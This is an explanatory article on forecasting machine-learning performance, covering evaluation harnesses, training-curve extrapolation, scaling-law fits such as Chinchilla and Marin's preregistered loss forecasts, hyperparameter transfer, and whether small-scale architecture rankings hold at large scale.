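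In the Standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference because the score was already close to its ceiling. The measured benefit of answer-time computation therefore depends on the software used to run the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

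The better harness was also cheaper: the best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. On the games and effort settings where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. A likely reason is that the model did not have to repeat its reasoning from a few moves earlier.

The 62.7% score may understate what a customer gets, because the Standard harness discards reasoning that the model would keep in OpenAI's own products. The gain above 62.7% is therefore not just a trick of the software. ARC Prize still prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

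Rankings are less reliable when they mix scores from different harnesses. After Astra's launch, people widely shared a comparison of its 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%. Astra's lead was about 55 points on that harness and about 92 in the mixed comparison.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to check those predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who took the test had no such help. But Astra wrote these tools itself during play, so a forecaster could not have listed them in advance as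 parts that developers would add.

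## Predicting the end of a training run from its beginning

OpenAI kept altering OpenAI Five while it trained, so its early and late scores came from different networks. Predicting how a run already under way will end is easier when the design, data and settings stay fixed. With a good prediction, developers can stop unpromising runs and use the computation for better ones.

### Extending the curve

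A *training curve* plots a model's score against how long it has trained, often in *epochs*, or passes through the training data. To extrapolate it, a forecaster records the score over the first part of the run, fits a formula and reads off the value at the end. One common formula is the power law

*y*(*t*) = *c* − *a* · *t*^(−*b*),

where *y*(*t*) is the score after *t* epochs and *c* is the level that the curve approaches. The size of the initial gap is *a*, and *b* determines how fast the gap closes. Suppose design A has *c* = 80, *a* = 30 and *b* = 1, while design B has *c* = 90, *a* = 50 and *b* = 0.5.

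| Epochs | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| 25 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 85.0 |

A leads for the first 18 epochs, but B finishes five points ahead. A forecaster could predict this at epoch 16, because B's score is still rising quickly. Predicting how high B's score will rise is harder, because its scores at epochs 4 and 16 fit curves with *b* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 equally well, and these reach 85 and 81 respectively at epoch 100. More measurements would help to choose between the curves, but real scores also fluctuate, which makes the choice harder.

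A forecast of a training run's later scores needs an uncertainty range. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues, 2023) starts with a large set of plausible curves, each a mixture of three formulas (including the power law) plus random noise. It gives more weight to curves that match the scores so far. The spread of the weighted curves at a later epoch gives the range, such as one with a 90% chance of containing the score. Every curve in the starting set ends higher than it begins, which is true of most training runs but not all.

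The older method for this calculation draws a large sample of curves for every forecast. Adriaensen and colleagues instead trained a transformer on artificial curves to make each forecast in one step, which was more than 10,000 times faster. They tested it on 20,000 real curves from 53 datasets. Stopping runs early based on its forecasts made model selection two to six times faster on 45 of the datasets.

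### Successive halving

Leading tools for choosing hyperparameters in 2023 still relied on a cruder method called *successive halving*, according to Adriaensen and colleagues. As *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes it, the method trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one remains. Each round gets the same share of the total computation. With eight candidates and 96 epochs to spend, the rounds would be:

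1. All eight train for 4 epochs, and the worst four drop out.
2. The other four train for 8 more, and the worst two drop out.
3. The last two train for 16 more, and the better one wins.

Training all eight candidates for 100 epochs would take 800 epochs in total. The method ranks candidates only by their scores at each cut, not by how fast those scores are rising. If A and B are among the eight, B trails A by 7.5 points at the first cut and by about 2 at the second, then leads by 1.6 at the third. B wins if it reaches the third cut, but it is eliminated in the first round if four other candidates score above 65 after four epochs.

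The risk of discarding good models early depends on how many of them start slowly. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) tested the extreme policy of judging every candidate after a single epoch. The policy did surprisingly well because, on commonly used benchmarks, good and bad models separated early. The paper suggests that the field needs harder benchmarks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) likewise found that developers can often drop models after one epoch without losing much final performance. Both results can hold even if the early leader finishes slightly behind the best candidate.

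An *optimizer*, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, can score poorly early in training and still catch up. *Narrowing the Focus* (2024) compared optimizers on networks that had already been pretrained. With 10 steps of training, the standard optimizer Adam scored 60.7 at a learning rate of 0.001 and only 15.2 at 0.0001. The lower rate led by 81.0 to 79.2 with 250 steps and by 86.8 to 85.6 with 2,500. These leads are smaller than the reported spread of about 3 points in each score. The 10-step scores were therefore a very poor guide to the size of the later gap, but choosing the higher rate because of them would have lowered the final score only slightly, if at all. Another optimizer, a fine-tuned version of VeLO, beat Adam at both rates with 250 steps, scoring 83.3, but scored only 4.1 with 2,500.

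*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers for pretraining language models and found that their ranking often changed over the full run. It also attributed many claimed advantages to poor hyperparameter tuning of the optimizer used for comparison, so an early comparison can mislead even when the ranking doesn't change.

### What large collections of curves show

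The largest collections of *learning curves* plot performance against the amount of training data instead of training time. In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) recorded such curves for 20 classification algorithms on 246 datasets, mostly spreadsheet-like tables. They concluded that error usually falls steadily as data increases, with diminishing returns.

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) thought this conclusion premature. They covered 28 algorithms and 265 datasets, measured each curve at four times as many points, and tested whether its irregularities were statistically significant. The table compares their reanalysis of the first database with their results on 72 carefully chosen datasets.

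| Shape of curve | LCDB 1.0 | LCDB 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| Gets worse somewhere | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| Gets worse, then recovers | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Ends worse than at an earlier point | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| Departs from diminishing returns | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Gets worse or departs from diminishing returns | 8.1% | 14.3% |

Up to 5% of curves could fail such a test by chance, so the smaller figures are weak evidence. But a curve counts as irregular only if the evidence is strong, so the test probably missed some irregular ones. The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do, since about six in seven curves showed no significant irregularity even in the second paper.

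The irregular curves also come mainly from a few algorithms. On the 72 datasets, 65% of the curves were irregular for one type of support vector machine and 49% for linear discriminant analysis, both older statistical methods. None of the curves were irregular for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. For simple neural networks the figure was 29%, and putting all the input features on a common scale reduced it to 7%. Many of the networks' peaks occurred because, at some dataset sizes, the last batch in each epoch contained only one or a few examples, which disrupted training. A forecaster should therefore check the particular algorithm's record before relying on an average over all of them.

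Two perfectly regular curves can still cross, as A and B do. Crossing rates vary so much between pairs of algorithms that Yan and colleagues report them pair by pair. They tested successive halving on five algorithms whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm. In the second, when it started with only 16 training examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases, which is worse than the 60% expected from picking at random. Starting with 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups. Yan and colleagues chose the second group because its curves cross, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often the method fails in general.

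Yan and colleagues report that extrapolating with fitted formulas often does no better than choosing the algorithm with the best latest score, even though extrapolation takes the slope into account. This may be because fitting adds its own errors, like the four-point gap between the two forecasts for B. Formulas such as the power law also can't fit a curve that gets worse. Their typical squared error on such curves was more than ten times as large, even on the points used for the fit.

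In *Learning curve extrapolation techniques across extrapolation settings*, Kielhöfer, Mohr and van Rijn found that the performance of extrapolation methods varied with how much of the curve they were given and what they had to predict. Methods that learn typical shapes from other curves may do better than fixed formulas. In *Learning Learning Curves*, Turan, Tax and colleagues (2025) report that their method of this kind beat conventional curve fitting on their test database. That result does not establish that the method predicts better than the latest score does.

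### A partial run and a finished short run

Every point on an LCDB curve comes from a model that finished training on a smaller dataset. But a model scored partway through a longer run has usually not yet benefited from the lower learning rate that developers use towards the end. *EvoLM* (2025) compared language models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with snapshots taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The snapshots did consistently worse, both on general tests and in mathematics. A team that compares one design's snapshot with another's finished short run will therefore tend to favour the finished one.

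Even at the end of pretraining, it can be too early to tell which model will perform best after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested different learning-rate schedules through pretraining and a second stage called mid-training. A model whose learning rate fell during mid-training was the best at the end of that stage, but after fine-tuning the best was one whose rate had stayed constant throughout both stages.

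### Architecture search

*Neural architecture search*, the automatic search for a good network design, provides some of the best evidence on whether early rankings predict final ones. Researchers have trained whole sets of candidate designs to completion and published the results in *tabular benchmarks*. This avoids survivorship bias because anyone can look up how a rejected design would have finished.

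In the benchmark NAS-Bench-201, every network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection is one of five operations. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. The benchmark records each design's training progress over 200 epochs on three image datasets.

*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) used this collection and three others to compare 31 ways of predicting a design's final accuracy or rank. Some train each candidate briefly, and others learn from designs that have already finished training. *Zero-cost proxies* pass a single batch of data through an untrained network and calculate a score in seconds. For example, SynFlow calculates its score from the products of the network's parameters, and Jacobian covariance measures how differently the network responds to different images.

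The table shows results on the image set CIFAR-10. The last column converts Kendall's tau into decision accuracy, ignoring ties. The LcSVR method learns from about 60 finished runs how early progress relates to final accuracy.

| Predictor | Share of training it observes | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher (zero-cost) | none | 0.22 | 61% |
| SynFlow (zero-cost) | none | 0.53 | 77% |
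| Number of parameters | none | 0.54 | 77% |
| Jacobian covariance (zero-cost) | none | 0.58 | 79% |
| LcSVR | 0.4% | 0.67 | 83% |
| LcSVR | 1.3% | 0.76 | 88% |
| LcSVR | 5% | 0.82 | 91% |

Watching 5% of a run was enough to order about nine in ten pairs correctly if the forecaster already had finished runs of similar designs. Without finished runs, the best method in most of the collections was to add up the training losses over the latest epoch, which beat fitting and extending the curve. On a collection of language networks, the latest validation accuracy did even better. As with LCDB, a simple early score often ranked designs better than extrapolation did, though it does not forecast the final level.

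### Proxies and parameter counts

Only one zero-cost proxy, Jacobian covariance, had a higher tau than the number of parameters, which needs no data, and the difference was slight. None of the six proxies did well on DARTS, a much larger space of about 10¹⁸ possible designs.

Some proxies seem to measure size indirectly. According to *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (2020), SynFlow strongly favours large networks. Several others, including Fisher, favour networks without the shortcut connections that keep training stable. The correction signals in such networks grow out of control, and these proxies give higher scores for larger signals even though their size is not a sign of quality.

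Later work has not clearly overcome the problem. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calls parameter counts "surprisingly competitive" with all the leading proxies. ZiCo's developers reported that their newer proxy was the first to beat parameter count consistently. But *CoRA-NAS* (2026) tested ZiCo under a uniform procedure and found that parameter count was still the better predictor where designs differed in size. It concludes that no single proxy reliably beats size across different kinds of search.

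Combining predictors has worked better, evidently because each source contains information that the others lack. White and colleagues gave one model the design, its Jacobian covariance and its recent training losses, and in some settings the model's tau was 30% higher than the next-best predictor's.

### Picking the best few

A random sample of designs includes many poor ones, and a predictor can score well just by separating those from the rest. Developers who have already discarded the poor designs need a predictor that can detect smaller differences. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that proxies and parameter counts both correlated much less well with final accuracy among high-accuracy networks.

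In a related test, White and colleagues took the best five of 50 random designs and made 200 variants by changing up to three features of each. Predictors trained on finished designs did much worse on these variants than on random designs, because the variants looked so similar. Zero-cost proxies and short training runs did about equally well on both. The variants may still have included many that were easy to reject, because changing one operation can ruin a good design. This could explain the apparent conflict with the 2023 result.

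## Predicting a large model's loss from small models

Developers can extend a training curve only after they have paid for the start of the run. To forecast a very large model's final loss before committing to it, they train a series of small models with the same design, fit a formula to the losses, and calculate the loss at the size they intend to build.

### The formula and a worked example

The most widely used formula comes from the 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla:

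*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the model's final loss, *N* its number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited data. *A* and *B* set the scale of these two terms, while *α* and *β* determine how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

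Developers know *N*, *D* and *L* for each small run and have to find the other five numbers. A program adjusts those five to bring the predicted losses as close as possible to the measured ones, while limiting the influence of a few odd runs. The search can get stuck on values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. The standard procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) sets out, therefore starts the search from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result.

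Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit. They recovered the results of 245 runs from the coloured points in a published chart, left out five outliers, and obtained

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, 1 billion to the power 0.3478 is about 1,350, so the size term is 482.01/1,350, or 0.357. The data term is 2085.43/5,863, or 0.356. Adding both to 1.817 gives a loss of 2.530. The table has the same calculation for other sizes, all with 20 tokens per parameter.

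| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.796 | 0.826 | 3.439 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The last row is a model the size of Chinchilla. At that size, the irreducible loss makes up 92% of the total, which makes relative errors look small. A forecaster who measured a model with a 300th of Chinchilla's compute and assumed that Chinchilla would be no better would, by this formula, overestimate its loss by only 14%. But lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice the compute, and lowering it by 0.2% would take about 15% more. An error of 1% is therefore small compared with the total improvement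 but large enough to hide a valuable difference between two designs.

### Forecasts made before the result was known

The best-known forecast of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4. The company's 2023 technical report describes a simpler formula, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, in which *C* is training compute and *c* is the irreducible loss. OpenAI fitted it to models trained with the same method and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without looking at the run's early results, and reported that the forecast closely matched the final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. But OpenAI published the forecast only after the run had ended and did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders could not check the calculation.

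Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, now publishes its forecasts in advance. Its Delphi models were trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. *About Delphi* reports that the forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. For its next large model, a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, Marin predicted a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was within 1% of that (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens was also within 1% (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

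Marin's most ambitious forecast was for a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Its 18 trillion training tokens imply about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 25 times as much as the largest Delphi model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of its score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026. The team had planned to improve the model during the run, and regarded the forecast as a minimum. For example, it changed the mix of training data partway through. If the model did better than forecast, it would be unclear how much was due to these improvements and how much to an error in the formula.

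These forecasts are better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because Marin couldn't quietly drop the ones that failed. But the record comes from one team, which chose its designs partly for their predictability. Dial explains that the earlier runs would not have been evidence that a very different architecture was stable, so such an architecture would have needed a bigger advantage to justify the risk. An unfamiliar design might also be harder to forecast.

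Forecasts based on other people's models are likely to have larger errors. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that different families of models follow different formulas, although a formula from an older family, adjusted using one model from a new family, sometimes gives an accurate forecast for the new one. According to MIT News, the researchers think that random variation between runs makes about 4% the lowest error forecasters can expect, and that forecasts with errors of up to 20% are still useful for making decisions. Marin's results show that a carefully controlled series of models can produce errors well below 4%. An error of 20% seems too large to be useful for long extrapolations, since in the Chinchilla example a forecast of no improvement would have been off by less than that.

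### Two rules for dividing compute

The same formula can tell developers how to divide a fixed amount of compute. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The predicted loss is lowest when a small shift in either direction would gain as much from one term as it lost from the other, which happens when

*αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*.

The best number of parameters then grows in proportion to *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)), and the best number of tokens to *C*^(*α*/(*α*+*β*)). With the corrected constants, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about 3.3 times as large and trained on about 3.1 times as much data.

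In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had instead advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only about 1.8 times as much data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, say that early language models such as GPT-3 were undertrained as a result. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would have taken the same compute to train and reached a slightly lower loss, 1.99 instead of 2.01. A model that balanced size and data could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less training compute, and would have been much cheaper to run. These figures are only illustrative because GPT-3 used different data.

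Lourie and colleagues report that in 2024 Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to choices that mainly affect small models. One was whether to count the *embedding*, a table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This table has about 690 million parameters in the largest Delphi model, only 3% of the total. A small model with the same vocabulary, 256 numbers per token and eight layers of the same type would have about 33 million parameters in the table and 8 million in its layers. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out, so their small models looked smaller than they were and the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute.

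Another cause was *warm-up*, the period at the start of a run when developers gradually raise the learning rate. On a small budget, a larger model completes fewer training steps, so a warm-up of fixed length takes up more of its run. This puts larger models at a disadvantage on small budgets and again makes the best size appear to grow too quickly. The remaining cause was that the best hyperparameters change with model size.

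Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but the third, based on the formula, gave about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues found that an error in how the fitting program added up the prediction errors had made it stop before it reached the best constants for the formula. The same error made the range of uncertainty far too narrow. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

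The original and corrected formulas predict almost the same loss for the model with 1 billion parameters, 2.531 and 2.530. At Chinchilla's size, they predict 1.921 and 1.974. That gap is less than 3%, but under the corrected formula, reaching 1.921 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute. A team could thus fit its small models well and still badly misjudge the value of a larger one.

Later studies support scaling parameters and data at nearly the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting the models' parameters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the recovered Chinchilla data with a neural network instead of the formula. The network matched the data better but led to a similar split of compute between parameters and data, so this result does not depend on the formula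 being exactly right.

### How tuning can hide a scaling law

Forecasting from very small models would take much less compute. But in a 2025 survey, Margaret Li and colleagues judged scaling laws unreliable if they were fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie and colleagues, who cite the survey, suspected that poor tuning was the cause. They fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, checked it on models of 67 to 134 million, and then tested it on models of 268 million.

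At each size they trained models with many random combinations of hyperparameters, or *configurations*. They then fitted the law using different numbers of configurations per size.

| Configurations per size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 4 | No law visible |
| 16 | Too much noise to estimate a law |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but poor extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need this much tuning because fewer of their configurations are good. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random configurations would therefore include at least one that good about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. With sixteen, the chances would be 73% and over 99%. A light search leaves some of the small models with losses well above their best, which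 obscures the trend across sizes.

The number of hyperparameters that matter, *γ*, also falls as models grow, and it reached about one in the experiments. Near the best configuration, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. Lourie and colleagues estimate that the expected excess over the best loss shrinks in proportion to *M*^(−2/*γ*) after *M* random tries. Four times as many tries would halve the excess if four hyperparameters matter and cut it to a sixteenth if only one does.

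Why this happens is less clear. One possible explanation in the paper is that with unlimited parameters and data, any reasonable configuration would reach the irreducible loss, leaving nothing for tuning to improve. But the researchers tried many mathematical models of how the effects of hyperparameters change with size, and none worked consistently. They also note that defining the hyperparameters differently might change the pattern.

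Other refinements mattered less for finding a law, though some greatly improved its accuracy. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and data halved it. All six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with the explanation of Kaplan's result, because formulas that predict similar losses can imply very different ways to divide compute between model size and data, as the original and corrected Chinchilla fits do.

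All this tuning is practical because the models are so small. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 configurations would thus take a quarter of the billion-parameter run's compute with 34 million parameters, and less than half a percent of it with 4 million.

### Carrying hyperparameters over to a larger model

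Developers can't try 256 configurations of a model that takes months to train, so they have to work out its settings from smaller models. This is called *hyperparameter transfer*. The same learning rate will not usually suit both sizes, because each unit in a wider network adds up more inputs. If training changes every connection by the same amount, the unit's output changes more. A shift of 0.001 from each input can add up to 1 across 1,000 inputs and 10 across 10,000.

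Some developers define the hyperparameters so that the best values stay the same at every size, for example by building an adjustment for width into the network. Others fit a scaling law to the best values. Delphi's method includes a correction of (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3 for longer training, where *T* is the number of training tokens and *T*₀ is 2.5 billion. For the largest Delphi model, which trained on 628 billion tokens, this lowers the learning rate to about 19% of its starting point. The rule that Dial gives for the 535-billion-parameter model is

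learning rate = 0.087571 × tokens^(−0.3461) × width^(−0.3448) × √(tokens per batch).

Doubling either the number of training tokens or the width lowers the learning rate by about 21%, and doubling the batch size raises it by 41%. Lourie and colleagues think several transfer methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings, so a roughly correct value is enough.

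A setting can look safe in a small test even when it is close to causing trouble. Dial describes a test in which the Marin team applied a new optimizer to the embedding. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in the embedding's correction signal was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times that rate, it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times, it was about 700 times the median. The original run had looked fine, so the team found the problem only by testing higher rates. It then stopped using that optimizer for the embedding.

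### Why small errors grow with distance

Even with good tuning, a law fitted to small models becomes less reliable as the target model gets larger. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to several separate samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because the samples gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss, *E*. The formula's other terms are large in small models, so a fit can adjust them to offset an error in *E*. Those terms nearly vanish in a large model, which leaves the error in the prediction.

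This is a particular problem when comparing designs, because a team that extends the curves of two designs far enough is in effect comparing two poor estimates of *E*. Lourie and colleagues therefore warn against simply choosing the design with the lowest extrapolated loss. When they compared two placements of a transformer's normalisation steps, which design was predicted to do better in the long run depended on whether they assumed that both had the same *E*.

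The successful test was also a short extrapolation by commercial standards, to a 268-million-parameter model only eight times as large as the largest one used for fitting. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model uses 86 times as many parameters for each token as the test model has in total, and Kimi K3 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the test model. The experiment shows that scaling laws exist in tiny models, but not that a law fitted to them can predict a commercial model's loss.

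A better formula may improve predictions, but the choice of runs used to fit it can matter as much. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on several sets of runs. On one set, the Chinchilla formula's error was 0.77 within the range of the fitted runs and 2.46 far outside it. When the researchers fitted it to a more limited part of the same set, the errors rose to 2.51 and 9.82. Far outside the range, the new formula's error was only 1.57 with the limited part, but 2.32 with the fuller set, hardly better than the Chinchilla formula's.

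### What the forecast assumes

A loss forecast applies to a larger model only if training goes smoothly and the developers keep the design, data and training recipe the same, apart from planned adjustments such as a lower learning rate. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model was largely an enlarged version of one with 8 billion parameters. The recipe mostly carried over, but Marin's retrospective describes instability between about 70,000 and 80,000 training steps. The team had to change the architecture during the run, notably by normalising the queries and keys. The Chinchilla formula has no term for this kind of failure.

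Changing the data can change the loss without making the model better or worse. Marin's 67-billion-parameter model trained on more code than the 129-billion-parameter one. Code is easier to predict than ordinary text, so Dial cautions against comparing the two models' losses directly. Different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, cause a similar problem. If one model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5, both have a total loss of 500, so they predicted the passage equally well.

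The pretraining losses that OpenAI recently published for its own models show how much can change between generations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart, and that the loss then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI switched tokenizers after GPT-4 and had little unseen text to test on. If the pattern is real, nobody could have predicted it from the formula that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4, because it depended on the company's later choices about model size and training.

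## Whether the best design at small scale stays best at large scale

A scaling law describes one design. A developer choosing between two designs needs to know which will do better at the size the company plans to build, and the design that does better in a small test may not do better at that size.

### When two scaling laws cross

Take two designs, A and B, and consider only their *reducible loss*, the part of the loss above the irreducible level. Suppose it is 2.0 · *C*^(−0.05) for A and 2.4 · *C*^(−0.06) for B, where *C* is training compute as a multiple of the smallest experiment. A starts with the lower loss, but B's loss falls faster. The two are equal when

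*C*^0.01 = 2.4/2.0,

so *C* = 1.2^100, or about 83 million.

| Compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute the trailing design needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 | B needs 21 times as much |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 1.38 | B needs 4.5 times as much |
| 83 million | 0.80 | 0.80 | (level) |
| 1 trillion | 0.50 | 0.46 | A needs 6.6 times as much |

If the smallest experiment took 10¹⁶ FLOP, B would overtake A at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla's training compute. A team that compared the designs at several sizes, up to 10,000 times the compute of the smallest, would find A ahead every time. The only warning would be that B's loss fell from 20% above A's to 9% above it, which is why the slope of each curve matters as well as its level.

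Slopes are hard to measure precisely enough to predict where two curves will cross. B would take the lead at 4 million times the original compute if the exponents differed by 0.012 instead of 0.010, and at 7.9 billion times if they differed by 0.008.

When two designs have the same slope, the better one keeps the same compute advantage at every scale, so a small test is enough to rank them. Even a small gap in loss then matters. If the exponent is 0.05 and one design's reducible loss is 2% lower, the other needs about 1.5 times the compute to match it.

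### Ten architectures at several sizes

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared the slopes of ten architectures. They pretrained and fine-tuned more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The models have an older two-part design, in which one network processes the input and another generates the output. The table gives SuperGLUE scores for the standard transformer and three variants.

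| Size | Standard | Evolved | GLU | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 52.4 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | (no result) |

An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer, which mixes attention with convolutions (operations that combine neighbouring tokens). It matched or beat the standard transformer at the two smallest sizes but scored 3.2 points lower at the largest, despite using about 12% more computation at that size. This reversal is less clear on other tests. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, the Evolved Transformer trailed even at the smallest size, scoring 69.6 to the standard transformer's 73.6.

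The GLU model, which is closely related to the SwiGLU networks in most current language models, scored higher than the standard transformer at four of the five sizes and four points lower at the other. Its pretraining loss at that size was still lower than the standard transformer's, so the poor score looks more like an accident of fine-tuning than a weakness of the design. A team that had tested only at that size might have rejected a good component.

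The more serious objection to the study is that tuning may have distorted the comparison. Tay and colleagues trained all the models with the same optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of steps. They took these settings largely from T5, Google's version of the standard transformer, so the settings favour that design. Nobody knows how much better the Evolved Transformer would have done at the largest size with its own learning rate.

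Tay and colleagues found that the Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, had a slope of only 0.23 for pretraining performance against compute, compared with 0.54 for the standard transformer. Its largest version did worse than the next largest. They attributed this to how they had enlarged it and told readers not to treat that model as representative. Developers who took the slope at face value would have given up on mixtures of experts, which later became standard.

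The Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, did badly at every size and hardly improved with scale. Tay and colleagues advised caution about expensive runs with architectures that drastically change attention. That was good advice about the Performer, but it would also have counted against Kimi K3, which replaces ordinary attention in most of its layers. One architecture's failure to improve much with scale is weak evidence about later architectures of the same kind, especially ones that keep some ordinary attention.

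### The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

The clearest evidence of a difference in slope comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which produced modern language models. The *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), which researchers commonly used before the transformer, is a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues also trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, tuned the learning rate for both, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute.

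| Basis | Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 times |
| Experiments | Loss of 4.4 | 29 times |
| Extrapolation | Training compute typical of 2017 | 77 times |
| Extrapolation | Training compute typical of 2023 | 352 times |

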